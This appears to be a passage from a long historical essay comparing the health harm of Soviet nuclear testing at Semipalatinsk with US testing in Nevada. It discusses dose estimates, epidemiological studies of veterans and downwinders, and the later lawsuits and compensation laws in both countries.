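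Balmukhanov also used the high rate of illness in Kainar as evidence of a high dose, then used the dose to explain the illness. This is circular unless something else confirms the dose. Still, a village average could miss people who were badly exposed. About 19 miles northeast of Kainar, the fallout was heavy enough to give a person outdoors 117 roentgens. A herder grazing animals there could have received many times the dose of someone at home. Makhijani (2022), in *Summary of Health and Environmental Impacts of Nuclear Testing*, notes that accounts still differ on the doses and the number of people exposed.

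The authorities intervened in this dispute. Balmukhanov recalls that one night at the test site, the commander called him to the phone to speak to Avetik Burnazyan, the deputy health minister responsible for radiation safety. Burnazyan first threatened him, then tried to persuade him to sign a joint report. Later two men came to the room he shared with Atchabarov, described life in Siberian labor camps and implied that the doctors were helping imperialism. The doctors signed in the morning, on condition that the report include their dissent. When Balmukhanov looked at the report in 1989, the page with their dissent was missing.

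According to the abstract of Balmukhanov's account, the authorities dismissed him and his team in 1959 and banned him from Semipalatinsk. Balmukhanov himself dates the joint expedition and the night of threats to autumn 1960. Shkolnik's list of expeditions supports the earlier date, since it includes him among the leaders in 1959 but not in 1960. It also places him at a conference in 1962, where the Kazakh and Moscow doctors were still arguing about the results.

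### Soldiers and test staff

On 14 September 1954 the Soviet army held a nuclear exercise near Totskoye, in the Orenburg region of southern Russia. By the usual account, a bomber dropped a 40-kiloton bomb, which exploded about 350 meters above the ground, and some 45,000 troops then fought a mock battle. That is more than the 40,000 usually counted for all eight Desert Rock exercises. The participants had to promise to keep the exercise secret for 25 years, so a soldier who kept his word could not have told a doctor about it until 1979. Even in 1990 Balmukhanov mentioned the exercise only in passing, as "military studies" with nuclear weapons.

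The size of the exercise is a poor measure of the harm. The bomb probably exploded too high to leave much fallout nearby, but its neutrons would have made the soil beneath it radioactive, so a soldier's dose depended on how soon he crossed that ground and how close he came to the center. At Desert Rock I, where the bomb was half as powerful and monitors walked ahead of the troops, the average dose was less than 0.1 rem. Doses at Totskoye could have been similarly small if commanders kept the troops away from the most radioactive ground, and much larger if they did not.

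The evidence of high doses is clearer at Semipalatinsk. Participants in the 1949 test recalled that supervisors sometimes let staff receive 50 to 100 roentgens, either at once or over a year. The Soviet rules of 1950 allowed 25 roentgens in a single accident and 100 in a year. The American limits in the 1953 series were 6 roentgens for ordinary soldiers and 25 for the volunteer officers. But the Soviet leaders took some of the risk themselves. Burnazyan rode in the first of the two shielded tanks that surveyed the ground after the 1949 explosion.

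### Who could object?

Neither government asked people downwind for their consent. The AEC told Americans that the tests were safe, while Soviet officials told villagers in 1953 that they were making way for a military exercise. That year the Soviet testers began sending officers with radios to nearby villages, much as the AEC posted monitors in towns. In the 1960s the testers stopped warning residents because they thought warnings were unnecessary if they limited the size of the bombs and tested only in certain weather. In Qalam's *Kazakhstan Is Still Paying the Price for Nuclear Tests*, Kassenova, a historian of the site, calls the tests a crime but not genocide, because the government was not trying to exterminate the Kazakhs.

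External doses were much higher in Kazakhstan, where Dolon's residents received about 45 times the 3 roentgens estimated for St. George, Utah, through 1955. Part of the difference comes from where each country held its largest tests. The United States tested its thermonuclear bombs in the Pacific, where they exposed islanders instead, while the Soviet Union exploded its first one on the steppe. But children's thyroid doses may have been similar, since the estimate for Dolon falls within the 120 to 440 rad range that scientists gave for young children around St. George in 1953.

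Both countries were slow to measure radioactivity in people's food and drink. Soviet doctors first measured radioactive iodine in milk near Semipalatinsk in 1962. The AEC had collected milk near St. George in 1953 but had no method ready for testing it. The Soviet government was quicker to examine people, because it was willing to collect evidence of harm as long as it controlled who saw it. Its systematic examinations began in 1956, nine years before the US Public Health Service planned its thyroid studies in Utah.

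Americans had more ways to object than Soviet citizens did. Utah refused to endorse the AEC's findings on the dead sheep, the owners went to court, and a local newspaper and a senator questioned the tests. These objections forced officials to answer in public, but they did not end testing in Nevada.

Soviet objections stayed inside the government. Between 1952 and 1954, Balmukhanov and his colleagues repeatedly complained through the regional Communist Party leader that the radiation limit for residents was too high. Balmukhanov says the health ministry cut the limit from 50 to 5 roentgens in 1956, though Shkolnik gives different limits and dates. From 1958, the ministry's representative was supposed to decide jointly with the test directors whether to go ahead with each test. But Burnazyan, who instructed the representatives, also ran the nuclear industry's health service. Like the AEC,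 his office was responsible for both helping the weapons program and protecting people from it.

### Closing the site

After the 1963 treaty, all the Semipalatinsk tests took place underground, but only about half kept all their radioactive material below the surface. Most of the others leaked small amounts of gas. A few released much more, including an explosion in January 1965 that dug a crater for a reservoir.

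Open protest became possible in the late 1980s, as Soviet censorship weakened. In February 1989 the Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named for the American and Soviet test sites. Citizens and workplaces sent Kazakh officials many messages demanding an end to the tests, and in November Kazakhstan's legislature took the issue to Moscow. The same month, a Soviet deputy health minister told a rally in Semipalatinsk that the Kazakh health ministry would take over the secret clinic.

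The last test took place on 19 October 1989, but the Soviet government did not give up the site. In November 1990, a research plan for the region still included preparing for underground tests that would not disturb the population's welfare. Caspian Post's *Worse than Chernobyl* credits the movement with closing the site. The movement turned private complaints into a demand that Kazakh leaders could not easily ignore, but the central government was also losing its power to overrule them. On 29 August 1991, a week after a failed coup in Moscow and exactly 42 years after the first explosion, President Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan closed the site by decree.

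## How many people were harmed?

Cancers caused by nuclear tests look the same as any others, so researchers can only estimate how many there were. The tests probably caused about 100 extra cancer deaths among some 220,000 American atomic veterans. Fallout from Nevada probably caused tens of thousands of thyroid cancers across the United States, most of them not fatal. Near Semipalatinsk, many people received doses large enough to cause cancer, but there is no reliable total. One economist has estimated that Nevada fallout killed up to several hundred thousand Americans, which is hard to reconcile with the doses they received.

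### Two ways of counting

Researchers can estimate the extra cancer deaths in a group by adding up everyone's doses, which gives a total in person-rem, and multiplying that total by the chance of a fatal cancer per rem. Under the linear no-threshold model, a thousand people with 1 rem each would have the same number of extra deaths as a hundred people with 10 rem each, because both groups total 1,000 person-rem.

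This method can estimate harm that is too small to see in death records. But it depends on the doses being right, and on a risk figure that comes largely from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many of whom received much larger doses all at once. It would also give an estimate of deaths above zero even if small doses were harmless.

Researchers can instead compare disease in exposed people with disease in similar unexposed people. This can reveal harm that nobody predicted. However, chance or differences between the groups in smoking, diet or medical care can hide a small effect or create a false one. Researchers can check for this by comparing people within the exposed group. If radiation caused the illness, it should generally be more common among those with higher doses.

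### The calculation for veterans

In 1995 ACHRE estimated the harm to atomic veterans by multiplying. It assumed that the men with film badges, whose average dose was 0.6 rem, were roughly typical of all participants:

220,000 people × 0.6 rem × 8 deaths per 10,000 person-rem ≈ 106 deaths

About eight of these deaths would be among the 1,200 men who received more than 5 rem. With today's common, lower risk estimate of 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, the total would be 66.

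The committee expected about 48,000 of the veterans to die of cancer eventually. If its estimate is right, radiation caused about one in 450 of those deaths.

A study could not detect an excess this small. In a group of 220,000, chance could easily move the number of cancer deaths by 200 in either direction, and occasionally by 400. Researchers would also need to estimate the number of deaths expected without radiation to within about 0.2 percent. If the veterans smoked slightly more than the men in the comparison group, the extra lung cancers would hide any effect of the tests.

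The estimated number of deaths rises in proportion to the dose. If the veterans received twice as much radiation as their badges indicate, the tests caused about 210 deaths. If they received ten times as much, the total is about 1,060, or 2 percent of the expected cancer deaths. An excess of that size would be too large to attribute to chance, but a difference in smoking could still explain it.

An error of that size across all the tests is unlikely, because the badges would have to be badly wrong for most of the men who wore them. Large errors for particular groups are more plausible, especially in 1953, when few soldiers had their own badge. If all 20,100 participants that year had received 6 rem, the Army's limit for the series, the estimate would rise by about 87 deaths, to just over 190. The risk per rem is also uncertain. ACHRE put its random error at a factor of about 1.4, which gives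 a range of roughly 75 to 150 deaths for the original estimate, before allowing for any error in the doses or the model.

### Studies of the veterans

In 1980 the Centers for Disease Control reported nine cases of leukemia among 3,224 men who had taken part in the Smoky test of 1957. A later count found 10, compared with 4.0 expected from national rates. An effect of radiation is likely to show up as leukemia, because the disease is rare, unusually sensitive to radiation and appears fairly soon after exposure. There was no excess of other cancers, and the men's total of 112 cancers was slightly below the 117.5 expected.

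A group with an expected 4.0 cases would have 10 or more by chance a little less than 1 percent of the time. But the United States held more than 200 atmospheric tests. If each had a group like this one, one or two of the groups would probably have a cluster as large as Smoky's even if radiation had no effect.

The recorded doses at Smoky were also too low to explain the leukemias. By the committee's risk estimate, it would take an average dose of about 2.3 rem to cause six extra fatal cancers of any kind, and considerably more to cause six extra leukemias, because leukemia is only one of the cancers radiation causes. ACHRE left open whether the cluster was due to chance, to unrecorded high doses in a few men or to something else.

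The National Academy of Sciences then studied 46,186 participants in five test series. Its 1985 report confirmed the excess of leukemia at Smoky but found none in any series as a whole. The study turned out to have included 4,500 men who had never taken part and left out 15,000 who had. According to the National Academies, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the study flawed in the title of a 1992 report. Including the wrong men would have diluted any real excess by about a tenth. Leaving out the 15,000 was potentially worse, since their doses or health might have differed from those of the participants studied.

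The Institute of Medicine's *The Five Series Study* (2000) later repeated the research with corrected lists. It compared 68,168 participants with 64,781 other veterans of similar age, rank, service and type of unit, following the men for a combined total of more than 5 million years. The two groups had similar overall risks of death.

In a study of 8,554 Navy veterans of Hardtack I, a 1958 test series in the Pacific, the veterans' death rate was 10 percent higher than that of a military comparison group. Sixty-six of them died of digestive cancers, where 44.9 such deaths were expected. According to the National Academies' *Mortality of Veteran Participants in the CROSSROADS Nuclear Test* (1996), the true increase in digestive cancer deaths could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 104 percent. The researchers found no excess of leukemia or of cancer overall.

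Radiation is a poor explanation for those 21 extra deaths. The men's average dose was 0.388 rem, which would cause about three fatal cancers of all kinds in a group this size. Although the 1,094 men who received more than 1 rem had 42 percent more cancer deaths than expected, no type of cancer clearly increased with dose. The researchers neither concluded that the tests had raised the men's risk nor ruled it out.

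### Why soldiers are healthier than average

Armies reject recruits with serious illnesses and require soldiers to stay fit enough to serve, so soldiers are healthier than other people their age. This healthy-soldier effect can hide harm when researchers compare veterans with the general population. If soldiers would ordinarily have a death rate 15 percent below the national average, a group of veterans with an average death rate is dying at a higher rate than expected.

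Comparing veterans with other veterans helps, but the comparison group can be unusual too. A study of British test participants found 28 cases of leukemia and multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, compared with six in a matched group. The participants' rates were only slightly above the national average, while the matched group's were far below it. The excess did not increase with dose, and ACHRE considered its cause unresolved.

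The largest recent American study, led by the epidemiologist John Boice, followed 114,270 men from eight test series until 2010, by which time 60 percent had died. The healthy-soldier effect faded, and after 50 years the men's overall death rate matched the national average. Their cancer death rate was then 10 percent above average, mainly because of cancers linked to smoking, and the military had put cigarettes in their rations. Deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, were 56 percent above average, which the researchers attributed to exposure aboard Navy ships.

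These results show how other hazards can hide the effects of radiation. A 10 percent increase in ACHRE's 48,000 expected cancer deaths would add 4,800 deaths, about 45 times its estimate for radiation.

Boice's team therefore compared men with higher and lower doses, and found no increase with dose in leukemia, heart disease or cancers of the lung, prostate, breast or brain. The result is good evidence against a very large hidden risk, because it rules out risks per rem two to four times those in other studies. But the study could have missed some harm. ACHRE's method would predict about 55 extra cancer deaths in this group, too few for the study to detect. Random errors in the men's estimated doses could also have hidden a weak trend.

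The brain cancer result shows why a single finding can mislead. *Ionizing radiation exposure during adulthood and risk of developing central nervous system tumors*, a review by Lopes, Baudin and colleagues (2022), reports that brain cancer deaths in Boice's cohort fell as dose rose, by more than chance would usually produce. Radiation is unlikely to protect people from brain cancer. When researchers test many diseases, some will seem to rise or fall with dose by chance.

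### Leukemia and thyroid disease downwind

Cancer deaths in the Utah towns are hard to study for the same reason. St. George had about 4,500 people and an estimated dose of 3 roentgens through 1955. By ACHRE's risk figure, that dose would cause about 11 fatal cancers in a town where about 900 people would die of cancer anyway. Researchers have therefore concentrated on childhood leukemia and thyroid disease, which are rarer and more readily caused by radiation.

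In 1979 Joseph Lyon and his colleagues at the University of Utah published a study of cancer deaths among Utah children under 15. In the counties with heavy fallout, leukemia deaths were 2.44 times as common among children exposed during the testing years as among unexposed children, with a plausible range of 1.18 to 5.03. But the unexposed children in those counties died of leukemia at only about half the national rate, which nobody could explain, and the exposed children's rate was only slightly above the national rate.

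In 1984 Charles Land and other scientists checked the finding against national death records and found no pattern that supported it. They attributed the apparent increase to an unusually low leukemia rate in southern Utah in the late 1940s. There were so few deaths that either explanation could be right.

In a 1990 study, Walter Stevens and his colleagues estimated the radiation doses to the bone marrow of 1,177 Utah residents who had died of leukemia and 5,330 who had died of other causes. Those who died of leukemia tended to have slightly higher doses, but the overall trend could have been due to chance. The link was clearest for acute leukemia in people who were under 20 when exposed and died before 1964. Radiation would be expected to produce this pattern, since children are more sensitive to it and leukemia appears soon after exposure. However, few deaths fell into that group, so the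 size of the increase is very uncertain.

The evidence on thyroid disease is somewhat stronger. In the 1980s Richard Kerber and his colleagues re-examined people whom the Public Health Service had examined as schoolchildren in the 1960s. The AEC had considered trying to stop those earlier studies. Kerber's team estimated thyroid doses for 2,473 people from where each had lived and how much milk they had drunk. In 1993 they reported 19 thyroid tumors, including benign ones. Tumors were 3.4 times as common among people with more than 40 rad as among those with the lowest doses. For cancers alone, the increase with dose could have been due to chance. The study also relied on families' memories of how much milk a child had drunk about 30 years earlier.

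Scientists have also estimated the number of thyroid cancers nationwide by multiplying dose by risk. *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy* (Meyers, 2021) reports Simon and Bouville's estimate that the Nevada tests caused about 49,000 thyroid cancers, on top of about 400,000 that would have occurred anyway. They also estimated up to 12,000 deaths from other cancers. IEER, an American research and advocacy institute, gives a range of 11,000 to 212,000 for the thyroid cases. The range is wide because scientists had to estimate how much iodine landed in each county, how much of it children drank and how much cancer a given thyroid dose causes.

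Most people survive thyroid cancer. IEER assumes that 5 percent of cases are fatal, which gives about 2,500 deaths. Applying that rate to the whole range of case estimates gives roughly 550 to 10,600 deaths. Survivors may still need surgery and lifelong hormone treatment, so a count of deaths leaves out most of the harm.

### An estimate of hundreds of thousands of deaths

Keith Meyers, an economist, used county death records instead of doses to individuals. For each county, he found the first year in which it received more than 0.3 microcuries of iodine-131 per square meter, the median for the testing years. He checked whether the county's death rate then rose compared with counties that had not yet passed that level. Nearly all counties eventually passed it, 1,276 of them in 1952.

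After a county passed the level, its annual death rate rose by an average of 0.29 per 1,000 people, or about 3 percent. The increase peaked four or five years later. Meyers calculated that this amounted to about 359,600 extra deaths over ten years, including 80,900 from cancer. Another model, which used the amount of fallout in each five-year period, gave between 87,700 and 279,900 deaths from all causes. News outlets widely reported a higher range from an earlier draft, 340,000 to 690,000, as in beSpacific's *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew*.

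Meyers tried to rule out other explanations. He controlled for weather, income, education and race, and found similar results when he also controlled for age. Deaths from road accidents, which fallout should not affect, did not rise significantly, and neither did deaths from tuberculosis or diabetes. If heavy fallout had happened to land on counties where health was already getting worse, deaths from some of these causes might have risen too.

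The estimate of 359,600 deaths implies far more radiation than people received. Under ACHRE's risk figure, that many deaths among the about 160 million Americans who lived through the tests would require an average whole-body dose of 2.8 rem, almost the estimated dose in St. George. The average American received only about 2 rad to the thyroid and much less to the rest of the body.

The timing and causes of death are also surprising. Most radiation-induced cancers other than leukemia take ten years or more to appear, yet the extra deaths peaked within five. More than three-quarters of them were not from cancer. Radiation can contribute to heart disease and stroke, but the known effects are small. In *Risk of Developing Non-Cancerous Central Nervous System Diseases*, Lopes, Leuraud and colleagues (2022) pooled studies of stroke and other diseases of the brain's blood vessels. They estimated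 that a dose of 10 rad raised the death rate from these diseases by about 1 percent, which was not clearly different from zero.

Meyers argues that small doses may do more harm per rem than the linear model assumes, and in his data the effect levels off at higher amounts of fallout. If he is right, the usual method badly underestimates the harm. But a risk that large should also have appeared among the 114,270 veterans, unless it applies mainly to children or to radioactive material that people eat and drink. More likely, something else changed death rates in the counties where fallout landed. Meyers's estimates vary fourfold between his models, which is another reason for caution.

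Two other studies of death records have similar problems. *Long-Run Effect of Radiation Exposure on Mortality* (Han, 2024) linked fallout to individual death records and found that exposure before age 15 shortened lives by an average of 16 months. If each radiation death shortened a life by 15 years, about one in 11 exposed children would have had to die this way. At the usual risk figure, that would require a dose of more than 100 rem, which is closer to the dose in Dolon than in St. George.

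Körblein (2023), in *Statistical modeling of trends in infant mortality after atmospheric nuclear weapons testing*, estimated about 569,000 extra infant deaths in the United States from 1950 to 2000. He assumed that infant mortality would have fallen along a smooth curve without the tests, and treated deaths above that curve as a possible effect of fallout. He acknowledges that nobody can verify this assumption. His model also has a bump around 1988, 25 years after the United States stopped testing in the open air.

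Meyers's work supports the planners' view that Nevada was safer than the other deserts they considered. He used an air pollution model to estimate how many people would be exposed to particles from each county. By this estimate, exposure would have been 2.2 times as high from White Sands as from the Nevada site, 4.1 times as high from Dugway and 2.25 times as high from Cape Hatteras on the Carolina coast. The model leaves out iodine brought down by rain, and testers on the coast could have waited for the wind to blow out to sea.

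### Semipalatinsk

Doses were much higher near Semipalatinsk, so an increase in cancer should be easier to detect. The main evidence comes from the roughly 20,000 people whom the secret clinic followed, half of them from exposed villages. Researchers later studied deaths in this group between 1960 and 1999, and Auganbayeva, Lipikhina and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Registration of the Population Living Around the Semipalatinsk Test Site*. Exposed people died of stomach cancer at 2.29 times the comparison group's rate, of lung cancer at 2.77 times and of esophageal cancer at 3.29 times. Their death rate from all causes was 1.83 times as high.

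Radiation probably explains only part of this difference. In 2005 Susanne Bauer and her colleagues estimated from the whole cohort that 100 rem raised the death rate from solid cancers by 177 percent. When they compared only exposed people with one another, the estimate fell to 81 percent. The trend among exposed people is good evidence that radiation had some effect, but the drop suggests that the comparison group also differed from them in other ways.

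Both figures depend on old dose estimates that were probably too high. Grosche, Zhunussova and colleagues (2015) report in *Studies of Health Effects from Nuclear Testing near the Semipalatinsk Nuclear Test Site* that a newer American and Russian method gives an average dose of about 9 rad and a maximum of 63, so researchers had to revise the cancer analysis. Official Kazakh methods still give much larger doses. ACHRE's risk figure implies about 70 cancer deaths if the 10,000 exposed people in the cohort received 9 rem each, and about 690 if they each received 86 rem, a typical official dose for the most exposed villages.

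*Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality in Populations Living Around the Semipalatinsk Nuclear Test Site* (Dyussupov, Kissina and colleagues, 2026) is based on the official doses. It covers 2,192 cancer deaths from 1949 to 2024 in two exposed districts and one with much lower doses. In the late 1960s, the cancer death rate in the exposed districts was about six times the rate in the lower-dose district.

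A dose of 86 rem cannot account for most of that gap. On the risk figures above, it would raise a person's chance of dying of cancer by roughly a third at most. The districts also differed in ethnic makeup, and doctors in the less exposed district may have recorded fewer deaths as cancer. The doses are also doubtful. The study gives a median of 89 rem for Karaul, Sarzhal and Kainar and says it counted only external radiation, but the Institute of Biophysics and Turapin had estimated 7 to 56 rad for those villages. The study also found fewer breast cancer deaths at higher doses, which it attributes to possible problems with the data, not to any benefit from radiation.

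Results for heart disease also depend heavily on the dose estimates and comparison group. Using the newer, lower estimates, Grosche and colleagues found no effect on deaths from heart and circulatory disease in the clinic's cohort. Using the official estimates, Dyussupov, Shabdarbayeva and colleagues (2025) found in *Long-Term Exposure to Ionizing Radiation from the Semipalatinsk Nuclear Test Site* that more than 60 rem multiplied the risk by seven. An effect that large is hard to believe, given how weak the link is in other exposed groups.

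The thyroid findings are more consistent. Doctors used ultrasound to examine 2,994 residents of eight villages and found more thyroid nodules, or lumps, in people who had received higher doses. The increase per rad was compatible with the increase seen in atomic bomb survivors and patients exposed to medical X-rays. This is evidence of thyroid damage, but it can't be used to count cancers because most nodules are harmless.

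Drozdovitch, Lipikhina and colleagues (2025), in *Thyroid doses estimated for a cohort of people exposed to fallout*, have since recalculated the doses for an enlarged group of 3,183 people, most of whom were under 21 when first exposed. The average was 43 rad, but half the people received less than 13, and one received 1,370. Milk from cows and mares was the main source. The 1951 test gave the highest average dose, 110 rad, even though the testers had waited for a safer wind. For most people the estimates are uncertain by a factor of two to four, partly because Soviet teams had measured radiation in only 35 of the 146 settlements where members of the group had lived.

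### What does 1.5 million people affected mean?

Kazakh officials and United Nations documents often put the number of people affected by the Semipalatinsk tests at about 1.5 million. Dyussupov and colleagues explain that this is an estimate of people directly exposed to radiation. It includes both high and very low doses, and most of these people may not have become ill because of the tests.

The number of deaths depends on how much radiation people received. If 1.5 million people received an average of 1 rem, ACHRE's risk figure gives 1,200 extra cancer deaths. If the average was 10 rem, it gives 12,000. Both figures are illustrations, not estimates of what happened, because nobody has reliable doses for the whole population.

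Kazakhstan's medical register has records of 375,253 people, including the children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren of those exposed, but it does not count illness caused by radiation either. Being on the register does not mean that a person is sick, and about 26,000 of its living members were born after the last test. Researchers can use it to find out whether exposed families have more disease.

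### How sure are the estimates?

The table lists the main estimates. The confidence ratings are based on the quality of the dose data, the comparison groups and agreement with other studies. The rows overlap, so they should not be added together.

| Group | Estimated harm | Method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic veterans | About 106 extra cancer deaths | Dose times risk | Moderate; unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten |
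| Smoky participants | 10 leukemias, 4.0 expected | Comparison with national rates | High for the count, low that radiation was the cause |
| Children in southern Utah | Leukemia deaths 2.44 times as common | Comparison within Utah | Low |
| People examined as schoolchildren near the Nevada site | Thyroid tumors 3.4 times as common above 40 rad | Comparison by dose | Moderate that there was an increase, low for its size |
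| US population, thyroid cancer | 49,000 extra cases (11,000 to 212,000), about 2,500 fatal | Dose times risk | Moderate for the range, low for any single number |
| US population, other cancers | Up to 12,000 deaths | Dose times risk | Low to moderate |
| US population, all causes | 87,700 to 359,600 deaths | County death records | Low |
| Villagers near Semipalatinsk, thyroid nodules | More nodules at higher doses | Comparison by dose | Moderate to high |
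| Villagers near Semipalatinsk, cancer | Higher death rates, no reliable total | Comparison with less exposed districts | High that there was some increase, low for its size |

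## How did governments later admit the harm and pay for it?

American courts ultimately rejected the main lawsuits over the nuclear tests, mostly because the law protected the government from claims about military service and policy decisions. Congress then paid atomic veterans under a 1988 law and downwinders under a 1990 law, without requiring them to prove that radiation had caused their illness. Kazakhstan and Russia passed their own compensation laws as the Soviet Union collapsed. Most people waited more than 35 years for payment, and some in New Mexico waited almost 80, so the prospect of paying gave officials in the 1950s little reason to be careful.

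### Claims foreseen in secret

Officials already expected claims before the Nevada test site existed. Stafford Warren, the medical director of the 1946 Bikini tests, feared afterward that there would be "difficult and expensive medico legal problems" if the Navy put crews back on contaminated ships. Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, was reportedly "very much afraid" that men who had been at Bikini would file claims.

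In August 1947 Groves attended a meeting called by General Paul Hawley, the head of the Veterans Administration, to discuss the problem. Hawley's agency set up a committee that included Warren. The agency gave it a bland name, the Central Advisory Committee, because it did not want the public to know that the agency might face disability claims. The committee proposed the confidential Atomic Medicine Division, which never began work.

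The agency's inspector general later concluded that the feared claims from Bikini did not materialize. But ACHRE found signs of secret files. A 1959 memo recommended George Lyon, the agency's adviser on atomic medicine, for an award. It credited him with keeping classified records that were "essential to proper evaluation of claims" from servicemen who had worked on the bomb project. ACHRE could not find those records. The evidence shows that officials secretly prepared for future claims, but it does not show that a secret office spent years defeating veterans' claims.

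### Two rules that stopped lawsuits

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, much as they could sue a private company. Its exceptions include injuries in military service and policy decisions (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

The military exception comes from the Supreme Court's *Feres v. United States* (1950), decided two weeks before Truman approved the Nevada site. An officer had died in a barracks fire caused by a defective heating system. The Court ruled that service members cannot sue the government over injuries that arise from their service. Judges have since defended the rule mainly on the grounds that lawsuits would weaken military discipline and that injured soldiers can already receive veterans' benefits without proving fault.

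Stanley Jaffee, a soldier at Desert Rock in 1953, said his officers had ordered him to stand unprotected in a field while a nuclear bomb exploded nearby. He developed inoperable cancer in 1977. He sued the government and officials including Henry Smyth and Eugene Zuckert, the AEC commissioners who had questioned the extra bomb that spring. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Jaffee v. United States* (1981) that he could not collect damages from the officials, even if they had knowingly endangered him. The judges worried that commanders who expected to answer to a civilian court might not act quickly and forcefully enough. Two years earlier, the same court had allowed his demand that the government warn the other soldiers.

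For soldiers exposed to nuclear tests, veterans' benefits were a poor substitute for a lawsuit. A veteran did not have to show that the government was at fault, but he did have to connect his cancer to his service. This was harder for most of the soldiers at Desert Rock in 1953, because they had no radiation records of their own.

The exception for policy decisions covers any choice that the law leaves to an official's judgment, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". It was not specific to nuclear weapons. The Supreme Court read it broadly in a 1953 case about exploding fertilizer and again in a 1984 case about aircraft inspections.

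The Ninth Circuit applied it to military and civilian test participants in *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation* (1987). One plaintiff, Alice Broudy, was the widow of a Marine major who had taken part in exercises at two Nevada tests in 1957 and died of lymphosarcoma in 1977. Nobody had warned him about the radiation. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the government had warned no participants before 1977. It ruled that deciding whether to warn them was a policy choice, and that the government was protected even if no official had considered the question. It also feared that examining old safety decisions in court would "hamper the government in its future conduct of weapons tests".

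Some participants had sued the contractors that helped run the tests, such as the University of California and Sandia Corporation. In October 1984 Congress made the United States the only possible defendant in such cases, including those already under way, so the government's exceptions to liability applied to these cases too. Even before that, the contractors had little money at stake because the government reimbursed them for damages and legal costs.

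### The sheep owners' case

The Utah sheep owners who had lost animals in spring 1953 sued in 1955. Judge Sherman Christensen refused to dismiss the case on the ground that it challenged a policy decision. He found the AEC negligent because it had not warned the herders or tried to locate their flocks. But the owners lost in 1956 because the government's experts said radiation could not have killed the sheep. Two of the three experts who had once suspected radiation no longer supported the owners.

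After Congress held hearings on fallout in 1979, the owners asked Christensen to set aside his own judgment. He found in the District Court of Utah's *Bulloch v. United States* (1982) that the government had committed fraud on his court. Part of the dispute was about the word "now". The owners had asked in writing whether anyone in the AEC's investigation disagreed with its report, and the government replied that it knew of nobody who "now disagrees". Robert Veenstra, an Army veterinarian who had suspected radiation, testified in 1982 that he had never changed his mind.

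Christensen also found that the government had withheld important results from the AEC's experiments at Hanford. Lambs there whose mothers ate radioactive iodine were weak and died young, much like the lambs in Utah. He concluded that by 1954 some AEC representatives were using research and publicity partly to discourage lawsuits and win any that came, so that testing could continue "without obstruction by public opinion or judicial action".

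In *Bulloch v. United States* (1985), the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for Utah, reversed him by five votes to two. The majority pointed out that the Hanford results were public in 1953 and that the owners had received the investigators' conflicting reports before the first trial. The witnesses whom the government had supposedly pressured denied that it had. The Hanford ewes had damaged thyroids and the Utah ewes did not, and the experts considered that difference more important than the resemblance between the lambs.

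Judge Monroe McKay dissented, arguing that the court should have asked whether the government had tried to hide the information, not whether more diligent owners could have found it. He also thought Christensen, who had heard most of the witnesses twice, was better able to judge who was telling the truth. If Veenstra remembered correctly, the government's answer was at least misleading. But that would not prove fallout had killed the sheep, and the thyroid evidence still weighed against that explanation.

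### The downwinders' case

Nearly 1,200 people sued over about 500 deaths and injuries that they blamed on fallout. Judge Bruce Jenkins chose 24 claims to try first. The trial lasted 13 weeks, and he took another 17 months to decide. In May 1984 he ruled for the plaintiffs on nine claims and for the government on 14, and left one open.

Jenkins found that the AEC had not measured fallout enough or told people enough about it. The agency had not systematically measured the radioactivity inside residents' bodies. He also found that it had decided not to test milk because it did not want to alarm the public, although monitors had quietly collected some milk in St. George in 1953.

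The Tenth Circuit's *Allen v. United States* (1987) reversed all nine rulings against the government. The judges thought the plaintiffs were probably right that the government could have planned better for safety. They still ruled for the government because planning was a policy decision and nobody had shown that a monitor or information officer had broken a specific rule. The court did not decide whether fallout had caused the cancers.

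McKay agreed that the law left no choice, but wrote that the victims had "borne alone the costs of the AEC's choices". He said only Congress could divide those costs among everyone who had benefited from the tests.

Under the ruling, an agency that writes a strict safety rule runs a much greater legal risk than one that writes a vague rule or never thinks about the danger, because an employee might break the strict rule. In 1953 the test director's rules on wind and rain were unwritten, and the AEC later called its exposure limits "operational guides". There is no evidence that officials did this to avoid lawsuits, but it would have helped them in court.

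### Apologies and payments

Congress had started to help veterans while these cases were in court. A 1984 law let them claim benefits for disabilities related to radiation from atmospheric tests. Under a second law, in 1988, veterans who had taken part in a listed test and later developed a listed disease no longer had to prove that radiation caused it.

In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) of October 1990, Congress apologized on behalf of the nation to downwinders and uranium miners. The program paid $50,000 to downwinders, $75,000 to test participants and $100,000 to uranium workers. The government is still cautious in describing what it did. In 2026 a Justice Department official called the payments "partial restitution" to people who had faced a higher risk of disease for the sake of national security. With this wording, the government admits that it put people at risk, but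 not that it made any particular person ill.

President Clinton accepted ACHRE's report on 3 October 1995 and apologized to the people the government had used in radiation experiments and to their families. Most atomic veterans were not clearly among them. ACHRE estimated that no more than 3,000 of the more than 200,000 people at the tests had been research subjects. Many veterans who spoke to the committee were more concerned about their claims. They said the government's records of their exposure were missing or wrong, and that nobody had planned to monitor their health.

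### Paying without proof of cause

In an ordinary lawsuit, plaintiffs must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. For cancer, this usually means showing that radiation at least doubled the person's risk. By ACHRE's risk figure, about 250 rem would double a typical 20 percent chance of dying of cancer. The estimated dose in St. George through 1955 was 3 roentgens. The risk of leukemia or childhood thyroid cancer doubles at much smaller doses, but most downwinders would fail this test even if the government had no legal protection.

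Under RECA, people are eligible for compensation if they lived in a listed area for long enough during the testing years and later developed a listed disease, so they do not need an estimate of their dose. Lawyers call this presumptive eligibility.

The rule covers many people whose cancers had other causes. By the estimates in the last section, fallout caused about 11 of roughly 911 fatal cancers in St. George. If all 911 families received $100,000, the government would pay about $91 million, or about $8 million for each death that fallout caused. That is close to the $10 million per death implied by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's spending guideline. The total could therefore be about right even though nobody knows which 11 families should receive it. The actual total would be lower, because RECA does not list every cancer and some families never apply.

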